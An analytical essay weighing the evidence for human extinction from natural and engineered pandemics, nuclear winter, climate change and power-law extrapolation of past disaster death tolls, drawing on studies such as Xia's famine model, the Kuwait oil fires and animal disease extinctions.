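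Killing the host reduces a virus's spread only if it prevents infections that would otherwise have happened. If most transmission takes place before people become seriously ill, a strain that kills them later spreads almost as well as one that doesn't. A milder strain that spreads faster saves only the people it reaches first, and only if it gives them immunity to the deadlier one. Natural selection also has no foresight, so it can favour traits that drive the population carrying them extinct. Theorists call this "evolutionary suicide", and Boldin and Kisdi discuss the conditions under which it can happen.

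Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept a cautious version of the trade-off. They think it makes natural evolution unlikely to produce a disease with the highest possible levels of lethality, transmissibility and global reach. That is a reason to expect few such diseases, but Prasad's argument depends on the stronger claim that such a disease would become milder soon enough after it began to spread.

### When has disease wiped out a species?

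No disease has caused human extinction, but some other species have gone extinct with disease as a suspected cause. *Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction* (De Castro and Bolker, 2005) starts from the simplest models, in which a parasite has one host species and its transmission depends on host density. The parasite always goes extinct before the host in these models. The paper also reviews studies of real populations, where the most common explanations for extinction were that the host population was already small or that the disease had a reservoir, meaning another host in which it could persist.

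The threshold no longer applies when another species tolerates the disease and acts as a reservoir, because the disease keeps returning however rare the vulnerable species becomes. A small population can also die out through bad luck alone. Below some size, a population may shrink even without the disease, for instance because its members can no longer find mates.

Smith, Sax and Lafferty (2006) attributed only 31 of 833 recorded extinctions of plants and animals to infectious disease, or just under 4%. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024) cite that count in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* but think it is probably too low. Pathogens are easy to miss, and it is hard to determine what killed a species after it has gone. Most extinctions also have several causes. The last known members of one Polynesian land snail species died of an infection in London Zoo, but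 other causes had already wiped it out in the wild.

The worst example is chytridiomycosis, a fungal skin disease of amphibians. *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues, 2019) combined published studies, the international Red List of threatened species and expert knowledge, and found that the disease had contributed to declines in at least 501 species. The paper classed 90 of them as confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers. Much of this evidence is retrospective, because the declines peaked in the 1980s, one to two decades before anyone identified the fungus.

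The fungus infects many species and persists in tolerant hosts and in the environment. McCallum and colleagues explain that tadpoles can carry it in their mouthparts and that its spores swim through water, so a frog can catch it without meeting another frog. It has also remained highly lethal, which shows that diseases don't always become milder. Even so, most of the affected species have survivors. Species with large ranges declined less severely, perhaps because some of their members lived where conditions didn't suit the fungus. But Scheele and colleagues warn that extinctions are also easier to confirm in a small area.

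### The rats of Christmas Island

MacPhee and Greenwood (2013), in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, found only one study that met reasonable criteria for identifying disease as the main cause of a mammal's extinction. It concerned two species of rat that lived only on Christmas Island, a 135-square-kilometre island in the Indian Ocean. A ship brought black rats there in 1899, and both native species were gone within nine years. Just before they disappeared, people saw sick rats crawling along footpaths in daylight.

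In *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island (Indian Ocean) Correlates with Introduced Infectious Disease*, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008) tested 21 museum specimens for DNA from trypanosomes, a type of blood parasite. They found it in six specimens, including two of the six Maclear's rats, one of the two native rat species. They could fully confirm only one of those two results. Three native rats from before 1899 had no trace of the parasite, but all three were bulldog rats, the other native species.

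The parasite's arrival therefore fits the timing of the extinctions, but its presence in a dead rat doesn't show that it killed the rat. The black rats might also have eaten the native ones or competed with them. Wyatt and colleagues think disease is the better explanation, partly because black rats live alongside another rat species on eight of the Marshall Islands. They also note that a native shrew survived on Christmas Island for decades afterwards, although it would have faced the same competitors. The evidence is suggestive, and it is the best available for disease causing the extinction of any mammal.

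If the explanation is correct, the case shows that disease can drive an abundant, fast-breeding mammal to extinction. MacPhee and Greenwood think the rats were vulnerable because they had lived for so long on only one small island.

### Which of these conditions do humans share?

Humans resemble these species in several ways. Many human diseases persist in other animals, so a disease could return after an outbreak among people had ended. Travel and trade connect most human populations and could spread a disease, as the amphibian trade helped spread the fungus. Humans also reproduce slowly, which makes it harder to replace the dead between outbreaks. The blood tests also suggest that contact between people may not fall in proportion to population.

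The Christmas Island case depended on a small range and a population confined to one place, but humans live at almost every altitude and in almost every climate. When avian malaria reached Hawaii, several bird species survived only on high ground that was too cold for the disease to spread. Unlike frogs, humans can also close borders and develop vaccines.

Reservoirs could cause human extinction only if they existed wherever survivors lived and the disease kept killing people who had survived earlier outbreaks. Those people would be more likely than the original population to have some resistance. Models in *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue in response to novel infectious diseases* suggest that adaptation is more likely to save a population from an infectious disease than from a stress that affects everyone permanently, because some individuals avoid infection and keep reproducing.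 However, adaptation takes generations, and humans would have fewer of them than frogs in the same period.

Diseases without a reservoir seem to have caused extinction even less often. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, a paper on a contagious cancer in Tasmanian devils, reports that no pathogen with only one host species is known to have driven that species entirely extinct. But it warns that the devils may spread the cancer by biting each other during mating, in which case transmission might not fall as their numbers do.

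The animal evidence suggests that natural disease is very unlikely to wipe out a species as numerous and widespread as ours. We can't use it to make a good estimate of the probability, because no other species has been comparable to modern humans in both numbers and ability to respond.

### Manheim's case that the record is less reassuring than it looks

Extreme natural pandemics are nearly absent from history, and earlier researchers inferred from this that such events are rare. In *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, Manheim (2018) calls this conclusion premature and argues that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record suggests.

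Part of his argument concerns an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. If a disease had killed every human 50,000 years ago, nobody would be compiling a list of past pandemics, so any such list will contain no human extinctions, whether the risk was high or low. But this bias applies only to outcomes that leave nobody, or almost nobody. A pandemic that killed half of humanity in the fifteenth century would have left plenty of people to write about it, so its absence from the record is evidence that such pandemics are uncommon.

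The strength of that evidence depends on how many pandemics there have been. *Global health 2050* counts at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between 1918 and COVID-19, all far less deadly than COVID-19. Adding the 1918 pandemic and COVID-19 makes eight in about a century, none of which killed more than about 5% of humanity. If 31% of all pandemics were much deadlier than that, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none of them among eight. Older epidemics add to the sample, but they happened in a world with fewer people, no aircraft and no modern medicine. Manheim is therefore right that the record does little to rule out pandemics worse than any in living memory.

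Uncertainty can also raise a very low estimate. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the annual risk of extinction from a disease is 1 in a million, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The weighted average is about 1 in 91,000, or 11 times the original estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie make this point about engineered diseases, and it applies to natural ones too. But almost all of the increase comes from the 1% assigned to the worse possibility, so that figure needs its own justification.

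Manheim's argument weakens the record of past epidemics much more as evidence about pandemics that might kill 10% or 50% of people than as evidence about extinction, because being unsure how often terrible pandemics occur doesn't explain how one would kill the last survivors.

### Would an engineered disease have the same limits?

The possibility of engineered diseases is the best reason to doubt that past epidemics show what future ones can do. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that no existing disease combines extreme transmissibility, lethality, resistance to treatment and global reach, although each trait occurs in some disease. They argue that biotechnology might one day allow somebody to combine them. If so, arguments based on what natural evolution tends to produce would no longer apply. Nor would arguments based on the long survival of humans and other mammals, because nobody was engineering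 diseases for almost all of that time.

A designed pathogen would still face other limits. It would have to reach isolated people and overcome differences in people's immune systems. It would mutate after its release, so Prasad's trade-off might then apply, though the doubts about its timing would remain. People would also respond to the outbreak, and to cause extinction the disease would need a fatality rate of almost exactly 100%. An engineered disease might overcome some of these limits, but showing that it could be worse than smallpox doesn't show that it could overcome them all.

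Existing harms from biological attacks are small. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a report that lists 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, which killed one person, and 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014. Only one of the terrorist incidents was deadly: the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people. States have done more damage. One Japanese attack in China during the Second World War led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

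Ord and Thorstad read the Soviet bioweapons programme differently. Ord emphasises its size: at its height, the programme employed 9,000 scientists and reportedly stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox and of plague. Thorstad quotes a bioweapons expert who concluded, with caveats about how much outsiders know, that the programme never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. Both accounts can be true. A state was willing to invest heavily in such weapons, but the results suggest that money and staff weren't enough to make them decisive in battle.

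Ord and Thorstad also disagree about the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried and failed to use anthrax as a weapon. Ord, like Millett and Snyder-Beattie, says that the cult wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad says the research record clearly shows that this is false. Even if Ord is right about the motive, the cult's failure is evidence about what such a group could do at the time, and Ord's argument depends on what similar groups will be able to do later. Thorstad complains that Ord offers only questions on that point. A reader objected that nobody could have empirical evidence in 2023 about amateur biology in 2085. That's fair, but Ord's figure of 1 in 30 then rests on a judgement about future technology, with very little support from past harms.

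Other estimates vary widely. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave median estimates of 0.05% for the chance that a natural pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and 2% for an engineered one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think these answers are probably highly subjective and unreliable. They also modeled pandemics that start with research on dangerous pathogens, whether by accident or misuse. They put the chance of such a pandemic at 0.016% to 0.8% a year and assumed that 1 in 10,000 of them would cause an existential catastrophe. At the upper end, the chance of such a catastrophe is about 1 in 16,000 over 80 years. Ord's figure, which covers engineered pandemics of every kind, is roughly 500 times higher.

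The model's first number draws on a detailed risk assessment of laboratories. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the second number, 1 in 10,000, "somewhat arbitrary", and they chose it to include permanent collapse as well as extinction. Choosing 1 in 100 would have made the result a hundred times higher, and no past epidemic or laboratory accident could have shown which choice was better.

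## How have extinction claims about nuclear war and climate change held up?

Epidemics have been recorded for thousands of years, but the only nuclear attacks have been on two cities, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which the United States bombed three days apart in August 1945. Writers and scientists have extrapolated from the harm done there to human extinction, and others have done the same with the damage from climate change.

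### Why Hiroshima could not settle the question

During the Cold War, people often said that the superpowers could kill everyone on Earth several times over. Martin (1982), in *Critique of nuclear extinction*, suggested that this idea of "overkill" came from extrapolating from Hiroshima, where a 13-kilotonne bomb killed perhaps 130,000 people, or ten for every tonne of explosive power. At that rate, 6,500 megatonnes, which Martin thought was more than a full-scale war would use, would kill 65 billion people, over 12 times the world's population then.

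The calculation works only if there are half a million undamaged cities like Hiroshima to bomb. A single bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima would have killed at most everyone in the city, about 250,000 people. At that rate, 6,500 megatonnes would kill 125 million. This argument from harm starts with a real death toll but wrongly assumes that deaths rise in proportion to explosive power.

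Nuclear tests also provided little evidence about whether a nuclear war could cause extinction. Governments exploded more than 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere between 1945 and 1980, and scientists learned a great deal about blast and fallout from them. But the tests took place over deserts, remote islands and the Arctic, where there were no cities to burn. Since 1983, soot from burning cities has been the main proposed cause of extinction in a nuclear war. If the smoke rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it can block sunlight for years and cause harvests to fail around the world. The fires in Hiroshima and Nagasaki couldn't show what would happen if hundreds of cities burned.

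### Schell, Martin and the arrival of soot

The American journalist Jonathan Schell made the best-known case for nuclear extinction in a series of New Yorker articles in February 1982, which became the book *The Fate of the Earth*. According to the London Review of Books' *The End of the Future*, Schell concluded that a large nuclear war could conceivably exterminate all human life. Martin (1983), in *The fate of extinction arguments*, read him as saying there was a good chance it could. Schell argued that the mere possibility of extinction was morally equivalent to certainty, because nobody has the right to gamble with the whole future. This argument gives a reason to avoid nuclear war but no evidence that one would kill everyone. The worldwide effects he could draw on were fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer, since research on soot had barely begun.

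Martin was a physicist who modeled the stratosphere and belonged to Scientists Against Nuclear Arms. He estimated that a major nuclear war would directly kill 400 to 450 million people, mostly in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union, and that famine and epidemics might kill up to several hundred million more. About 4 billion people, nine-tenths of humanity at the time, would survive. He had found only two substantial arguments for extinction. One relied on genetic damage from radioactive strontium and had almost no scientific support. The other relied on radiation spreading around the world, which would have required at least ten times the existing nuclear stockpile.

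Martin knew of the work Paul Crutzen and John Birks had just published on smoke from fires after a nuclear war. In *The global health effects of nuclear war*, from December 1982, he wrote that the smoke might cut sunlight in the northern middle latitudes by 90% or more for a few months. He accepted that this could cause widespread starvation if the war came in the northern spring or summer. He also pointed out that scientists had raised the threat to the ozone layer only in 1974 and the threat from smoke only in 1982, so they had probably not found every major hazard yet.

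The hazard looked much worse a year later. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) describes how Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues modelled several wars between the superpowers in 1983. They concluded that sooty smoke in the stratosphere could dramatically lower temperatures over large areas, an effect that became known as nuclear winter. In the same issue of *Science*, Paul Ehrlich and a group of mostly biologists expected months of cold and darkness to ruin farming in the Northern Hemisphere. If the smoke also spread south, they wrote, the human population might fall to prehistoric levels or below, and they could not rule out extinction.

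Ehrlich and his colleagues had a mechanism, which the overkill calculation lacked, but they had no evidence that the cold would last long enough, in enough places, to kill the people who survived the first winter. "Cannot be excluded" was a fair way to put it, but other writers were less careful. Pentz (1986), in *Finite Deterrence*, wrote that the possibility of extinction had been "evident" since the nuclear winter calculations came out. In their 1990 reassessment, *Climate and Smoke*, Turco, Sagan and their colleagues still thought that land under the smoke could cool by 10 to 20°C on average, but they described a threat to most of the human population, not all of it.

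### Were the Kuwait oil fires a fair test?

In January 1991, as Iraqi forces in Kuwait threatened to set fire to its oil fields, Sagan wrote in the Los Angeles Times that the smoke could cool much of the Northern Hemisphere. King Hussein of Jordan had predicted that carbon dioxide from the fires would speed up global warming. *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) reports that the fires neither warmed nor cooled the globe. According to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, the British Meteorological Office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had both forecast only a small effect on global temperatures.

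Hobbs and Radke's *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* reports measurements from two research aircraft in May and June 1991, when the fires were burning about 4.6 million barrels of oil a day. The smoke absorbed 75% to 80% of the sun's radiation in parts of the Persian Gulf but had little effect further away. The table compares these measurements with what nuclear winter calculations assumed or required.

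| | Nuclear winter | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|
| Soot, as a share of the oil burned | 3% to 10% | 0.3% to 0.6% in the combined plumes; 1.6% and 2.8% from two burning pools |
| Height of the smoke | Stratosphere, which began at about 13 km over the Gulf | Never above about 6 km |
| Time in the atmosphere | Months to years | Days |
| Share of intercepted light that the smoke scatters (lower means blacker) | 0.6 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

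The fires were a poor test of how high smoke from a nuclear war would rise, so their low smoke is weak evidence against nuclear winter. By one estimate, each burning well released about 300 megawatts of heat, and the wells stood about a kilometre apart, which made them a far weaker heat source than a burning city. Hobbs and Radke note that other researchers had correctly predicted that the fires would be too weak to push smoke through the stable layers of air above them.

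But Sagan had expected otherwise, and Zimmer (1992) reports that he, Turco and Crutzen all based their predictions about Kuwait on the theory of nuclear winter. The result is therefore stronger evidence against their judgement than against the theory.

The fires were a better test of how much soot burning oil produces. Hobbs and Radke thought that most oil fires in a nuclear war would resemble the burning pools, which produced well under half the average amount of soot assumed in the calculations. But oil and its products supplied only about 34% of all the soot in those calculations, so correcting for the pools would reduce the total by roughly a fifth to a quarter, far too little to eliminate the problem.

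The Kuwait fires also raised doubts about how much smoke rain would remove. Zimmer writes that the modellers had expected 75% to 90% of the smoke to stay in the air, partly because they believed that oil and water don't mix. The Kuwait smoke turned out to be good at forming cloud droplets, so rain could remove it quickly. But salt from the oil fields made up about 30% of the smoke's mass, and burning cities would probably produce much less salt.

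### How a war could starve five billion people

In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues published the most widely reported estimate of deaths from nuclear famine. They used a climate model to calculate how different amounts of soot would change sunlight, temperature and rainfall, then fed the results into models of crops and fisheries. They added up the food left in each country, assumed that international food trade had stopped, and estimated how many people would have too little to eat by the end of the second year.

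Common Dreams (2022) reports that the world's average calorie production would fall by 90% around four years after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reports that the worst case would put 5 billion people on the brink of death. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion.

Pearls and Irritations' *Ice age conditions after even "limited" nuclear war would starve billions* (2022) notes that the study used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion. Five billion deaths would have been about three-quarters of those people. The same share of today's 8.3 billion would be 6.2 billion deaths, leaving 2.1 billion survivors. That would be far worse than any disaster in history, but a fourfold reduction is smaller than the first of the ten tenfold reductions needed for extinction.

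The count covers only famine caused by the change in climate. It leaves out deaths from blast and radiation, as well as harvests lost for lack of fuel or fertiliser. It also depends heavily on how much soot the study assumes. The worst case involves 150 million tonnes of soot from about 4,400 warheads. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites work by Jon Reisner and others that predicts less soot and less severe outcomes.

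Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally supported predictions of severe cooling, while those at American weapons laboratories have generally doubted them. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in a credible first strike affects their judgement, but also says that neither side has been politically neutral. An employer's interests are a good reason to check a scientist's assumptions, but they aren't evidence about how high smoke will rise.

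### What the National Academies could not calculate

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (June 2025) is an independent review requested by the US Congress. The review committee ran no models of its own, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. It followed the causal chain from the choice of targets through fire, smoke, climate and ecosystems to human society, and found that uncertainty accumulates at every step.

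The National Academies committee judged scientists' ability to simulate the climate to be relatively robust, but had much less confidence in knowledge of how a nuclear war would be fought, how modern cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. According to Ross, researchers largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about whether a nuclear war would put that much there.

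The committee also noted that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles. Its own largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia's worst case. That makes the worst case less likely, though it doesn't show that a smaller war would be mild.

The National Academies committee concluded that researchers lack the data and models to connect a given war to precise effects on society. Without a reliable estimate of how many people a war would kill, researchers can't reliably calculate the chance that it would kill everyone. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027, which may narrow the range of soot estimates, but the later steps would still be uncertain.

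### What remains after billions of deaths

Even in Xia's worst case, humanity would die out only if food production failed in the places that cooled least, the failure outlasted the survivors' food stores, and every substitute failed too. Anyone claiming that a war started by an AI system would cause extinction would have to prove the same steps.

*Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* lists several ways of replacing lost food production that researchers have studied, including moving hardier crops to new areas, farming seaweed, building greenhouses and growing protein from microbes in tanks. According to the same review, trade would break down and countries hit by nuclear weapons would lose much of their industry, and with it supplies of fertiliser and pesticide. Building greenhouses and tanks requires factories, so they might not be available when people needed them most, though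 moving crops and growing seaweed require less equipment.

*Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself on frost-resistant crops during a nuclear winter. It assumes that all the country's foreign trade has ended and leaves out food already waiting for export. A case for extinction would need a similar analysis of every region where people might survive, and each would have to show that they could not feed themselves.

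*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* notes that nobody has empirical data on how severe a nuclear winter would be, so researchers have to infer it from climate models. This makes it hard to be confident of either extinction or survival. Still, the models that support the larger death tolls leave well over a billion people alive, and nobody has shown in comparable detail how the survivors would all die.

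### Six billion deaths from climate change

Climate change already kills people, for instance through extreme heat. In August 2019, Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, told the BBC that science predicted the slaughter, death and starvation of 6 billion people this century. Several scientists reviewed this claim for Climate Feedback, a website that checks claims in the media, and found that published research did not support it.

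There is good evidence that warming can reduce harvests and make some places dangerously hot. But Hallam's argument also required these harms to kill billions of people within about 80 years, despite migration, trade and changes in farming, and that claim is unsupported. About 7.7 billion people were alive in 2019, so even if he had been right, some would have survived. His figure described a global catastrophe, not the extinction implied by his movement's name.

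The lack of research supporting Hallam's figure could mean that such an outcome is very unlikely, or that few people have studied it. Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that few people had studied it. They called for research into how warming might cause mass deaths, societal collapse or human extinction, but did not claim to have shown that warming would cause extinction.

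Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that climate research already gave plenty of attention to extreme scenarios, including ones with implausibly high emissions. Both complaints have some merit. Many studies do use very high emissions, but Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, cites an analysis which found that less than 10% of the mentions of temperature rise in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concerned 3°C or more. More than 60% of the panel's authors who answered a *Nature* survey expected at least that much warming by 2100. Kemp accepts that the worst emissions scenario has become less likely as renewable energy has grown cheaper, but warns that lower emissions could still lead to high temperatures.

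But a study can assume extreme warming without examining how it would kill people. The debate over scenarios is mostly about how hot the world might get. An extinction claim also has to explain what would kill the survivors at any given temperature, which is a harder question.

### Kemp's route to the last death

Kemp says we do not know whether ecological breakdown, or any other suspected cause, could lead to human extinction. He complains that papers describing 5°C or 6°C of warming as "beyond catastrophic" or a global catastrophe never explain how it would lead to mass deaths. He also criticises Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000, for answering the easier question of whether warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. People could die out even if parts of the planet remained habitable. This criticism is fair, but Kemp also needs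 to explain what would kill the people in those parts.

Kemp finds Mark Lynas's book the most compelling of the popular books on the subject. Lynas thinks warming of 5°C to 6°C or more could lead to human extinction, and his main precedent is the End-Permian extinction, the worst mass extinction known. Kemp cites a study which found that 5.2°C of warming would probably cause another mass extinction. But many species survive a mass extinction, so we can't infer from the precedent whether humans would die out. Someone arguing that they would has to explain why farming, stored food and our wide range of habitats would fail to save anyone.

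Kemp doesn't expect a single hazard to cause extinction, and offers a deliberately speculative story about how several might combine. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4°C. After a hurricane hits New York, Western countries start spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. International tensions rise, a nuclear war breaks out, and the resulting winter disables the spraying system. Rapid warming follows, along with new animal diseases and a modified smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory. The survivors can't rebuild the industry they need. Eventually the last human, a Māori woman near Dunedin, New Zealand, dies malnourished and scarred by smallpox.

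In Kemp's story, a few billion people are still alive when the nuclear winter ends. Disease, hunger and the loss of industry then have to cut the population tenfold more than nine times to leave one woman. Kemp explains why life would be terrible for the survivors, but not why every community would die out. Losing industrial technology would certainly kill many people, but humans lived without it for nearly all of their history, although in a more stable climate.

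He argues more broadly that the outcome depends on how societies respond as well as on the hazard, and the record supports him. The Maya city-state of Caracol came through one drought with few signs of trouble but went into lasting crisis during a similar one, when it was already struggling with war and inequality.

The case against human extinction from ecological collapse also has a missing step, from local damage to global damage. EcoResilience Initiative's *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* argues that when volcanic eruptions or the herbicide Agent Orange completely destroyed local ecosystems, the destruction did not spread to neighbouring ones and the damaged areas often recovered quickly. It also argues that the Netherlands is still thriving after losing most of its biodiversity. But damaged land can recover partly because plants and animals return from undamaged land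 nearby, and the Netherlands can import food from countries in better condition. Neither would help if the damage were everywhere, so these cases are decent evidence that local collapses tend to stay local, but weak evidence about a collapse that is global from the start. The post also estimates that human survival requires only 5,000 to 100,000 species, though its author admits that the calculation is rough.

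### Does a record of failed prophecies refute the next one?

Palladium's April 2026 essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* groups nuclear war and global warming with pollution, overpopulation and, most recently, AI. It observes that people have repeatedly predicted that technology will destroy civilisation, and that civilisation has survived so far. It dates the first popular fear of this kind to the years after the First World War, when writers warned that increasingly powerful weapons would end civilisation, usually without saying which weapon. It finds little comparable public fear before then. Worries about running out of coal, for example, never spread far beyond intellectuals.

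This history suggests that such fears spread partly for reasons unrelated to their plausibility. Martin had proposed in his 1982 paper that people exaggerate the effects of nuclear war to spur others into action or to excuse their own inaction, and that white westerners may mistake the destruction of their own societies for the end of humanity. Pittock (1984), in *Comment on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"*, objected that labels such as "doomsday beliefs" lumped together many different positions held by sincere and thoughtful people. Pittock had a point, since a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that any particular estimate is too high.

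False alarms weaken the value of an alarm as evidence. Suppose people raise the alarm about 90% of real threats to civilisation and 60% of imaginary ones. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it raises a 1% probability that a threat is real to only about 1.5%. This calculation counts only the fact that people are worried. Any measurements or tested mechanism they have would carry their own likelihood ratios.

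It is also hard to count how many predictions have failed. Predictions about the effects of a nuclear war are untested because the war hasn't happened, and most of the century covered by Hallam's prediction is still to come. If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Some other predictions did fail, such as Paul Ehrlich's claim in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. His error doesn't change how much smoke a burning city produces, but it is a reason to give less weight to his judgement in the nuclear winter paper 15 years later.

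A failed prediction is more informative about a new claim when both depend on the same steps. The Kuwait fires are relevant to claims about nuclear winter because both involve soot from burning oil and its removal by rain, whereas the famines that Ehrlich wrongly predicted have little to do with either process. The Palladium essay itself says that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs separate evaluation.

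Nuclear war shows what can go wrong without that evaluation. By early 1982 the overkill calculation was plainly mistaken, and the arguments from radiation had little support. Someone who judged by that record alone would also have dismissed the next proposed mechanism, soot. There is still no convincing case that soot would cause extinction, but if Xia's worst case is right, it could kill several times as many people as Martin estimated.

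## Can the sizes of past disasters be extrapolated to the death of everyone?

The causal chains proposed for disease, nuclear war and climate change all lack a convincing account of how the last survivors would die. Some researchers study only the death tolls of past disasters, not the mechanisms. They work out how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger, and extend the pattern upwards. If the pattern holds up to the size of the whole population, it gives a probability for a disaster that kills everyone.

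Disaster sizes don't cluster around an average as people's heights do. Most wars kill thousands of people, but the Second World War killed tens of millions. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare, very large events account for much of the total. In one reconstruction of epidemic deaths from 1500 to 2023, which counts each year's deaths as a share of the people then alive, the worst 14 of the 524 years account for half the total.

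### How fast do larger disasters become rarer?

The simplest heavy-tailed curve is the Pareto distribution, also called a power law. It gives the chance that an event has at least size x:

P(X ≥ x) = (x/m)^(−a)

Here X is the size of the event, m is the smallest event counted, and a determines how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. An event ten times as large is less likely by a factor of 10^a, which is about 3 if a is 0.5, 10 if a is 1 and 100 if a is 2.

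Suppose we count only disasters that kill at least 1% of humanity. A disaster that kills everyone is 100 times as large as the smallest of these, so each disaster counted has a 100^(−a) chance of killing everyone.

| Share of humanity killed | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| At least 50% | 14% | 2% | 0.04% |
| At least 90% | 10.5% | 1.1% | 0.012% |
| 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |

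The chances in the bottom row range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 depending only on a, which researchers have to estimate from much smaller events. These are chances per disaster. To get the chance per year, we multiply by how often such disasters happen.

When a is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average size unless something limits how large events can be. The average of past disasters is then a poor guide to the size of the next one, which could be larger than all the earlier ones combined.

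### What do wars and epidemics give for a?

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2018) studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and measured each by its battle deaths. He fitted a power law to roughly the deadliest half, those with at least 7,061 deaths, and estimated a at about 0.53. He then simulated long histories of war with the fitted model and found that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be clearly distinguished from chance. In the same model, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is about 1,300 years.

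A billion deaths would be 12% of humanity. Taken literally, the same curve implies that a war that reached a billion battle deaths would have a one-in-three chance of reaching 8.3 billion, or everyone alive. That is impossible, because Clauset's data cover soldiers' deaths and most people aren't soldiers. Clauset was asking whether the long peace is a real trend, which didn't require extrapolating so far beyond the wars on record.

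Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years that each killed more than 1,000 people. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest events in a record, and adjusted for the limit that an epidemic can't kill more people than exist. They found an extremely heavy tail, with a tail exponent (a) below 1, and concluded that pandemics pose a potentially existential risk.

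Marco Marani and colleagues (2021) compiled epidemics since 1600 and measured the intensity of each, the share of the world's population it killed per year. The intensities covered four orders of magnitude and fitted a single curve, with an a of 0.71 in the tail. Duke University's announcement of the study added that a pandemic capable of killing everyone was statistically likely within 12,000 years, a calculation that wasn't in the paper. Humans have already lasted roughly 25 times that long, which suggests the extrapolation is too pessimistic about natural disease, even allowing for the fact that only survivors can look back.

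An informal analysis of Marani's data, extended to cover 1500 to 2023, shows how unstable such results are. The analyst divided each epidemic's deaths evenly among its years, scaled up the older figures to allow for missing records, and fitted Pareto curves to smaller and smaller sets of the worst years.

| Smallest year included (share of humanity killed) | Implied chance of extinction per year |
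|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 in 4,900 |
| 1.31% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 7.30% | 1 in 1 million |
| 7.39% | 1 in 93,000 |
| 10.1% | about 1 in 10³⁴ |

The last row uses only two years. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the perfect fit is almost uninformative, and the analyst agrees that the sample is far too small. The row above adds one more year, and its result is 29 orders of magnitude higher.

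The data for the worst years are also unreliable. The analyst assumed that the records from around 1520 capture about 6% of epidemic deaths, and so multiplied the recorded deaths by about 16, a correction taken from earlier work on wars. On that assumption, epidemics killed 10.1% of humanity in 1519 and 10.3% in 1520. With about half a billion people alive, that comes to around 100 million deaths in two years, which is close to the highest estimates for the whole population of the Americas.

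The same method applied to wars gave an astronomically low chance of extinction. But when the analyst fitted many kinds of distribution to the war data, the middle 90% of the estimates ranged from zero to 5% a year. At 5% a year, humanity would have an even chance of surviving another 14 years.

A reader who had worked with the same epidemic data reported that the worst pandemics are rarer than a power law predicts. A curve that bends downwards at the top fitted the data well and gave much lower probabilities for extreme events. Another reader pointed out that the deaths of the 1500s came from Old World diseases reaching people who had never been exposed to them, and that today's population has no such separate world to catch new diseases from. The analyst who fitted the curves accepted this and guessed that the real chance of extinction from a natural pandemic is below 1 in 10 billion a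 year, which means rejecting most of the estimates the curves gave.

### From one death to five billion

Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated much further to estimate the risk of extinction from biological weapons. They called their method "naive power law extrapolation" and offered the results as rough orders of magnitude. Past studies had estimated the exponent a at about 0.5 for attacks with chemical and biological weapons. If the smallest attack kills one person, the share of attacks that kill more than 5 billion is (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 1 in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that there is one attack a year and that one in ten disasters of that size would eventually lead to extinction. This gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million per year.

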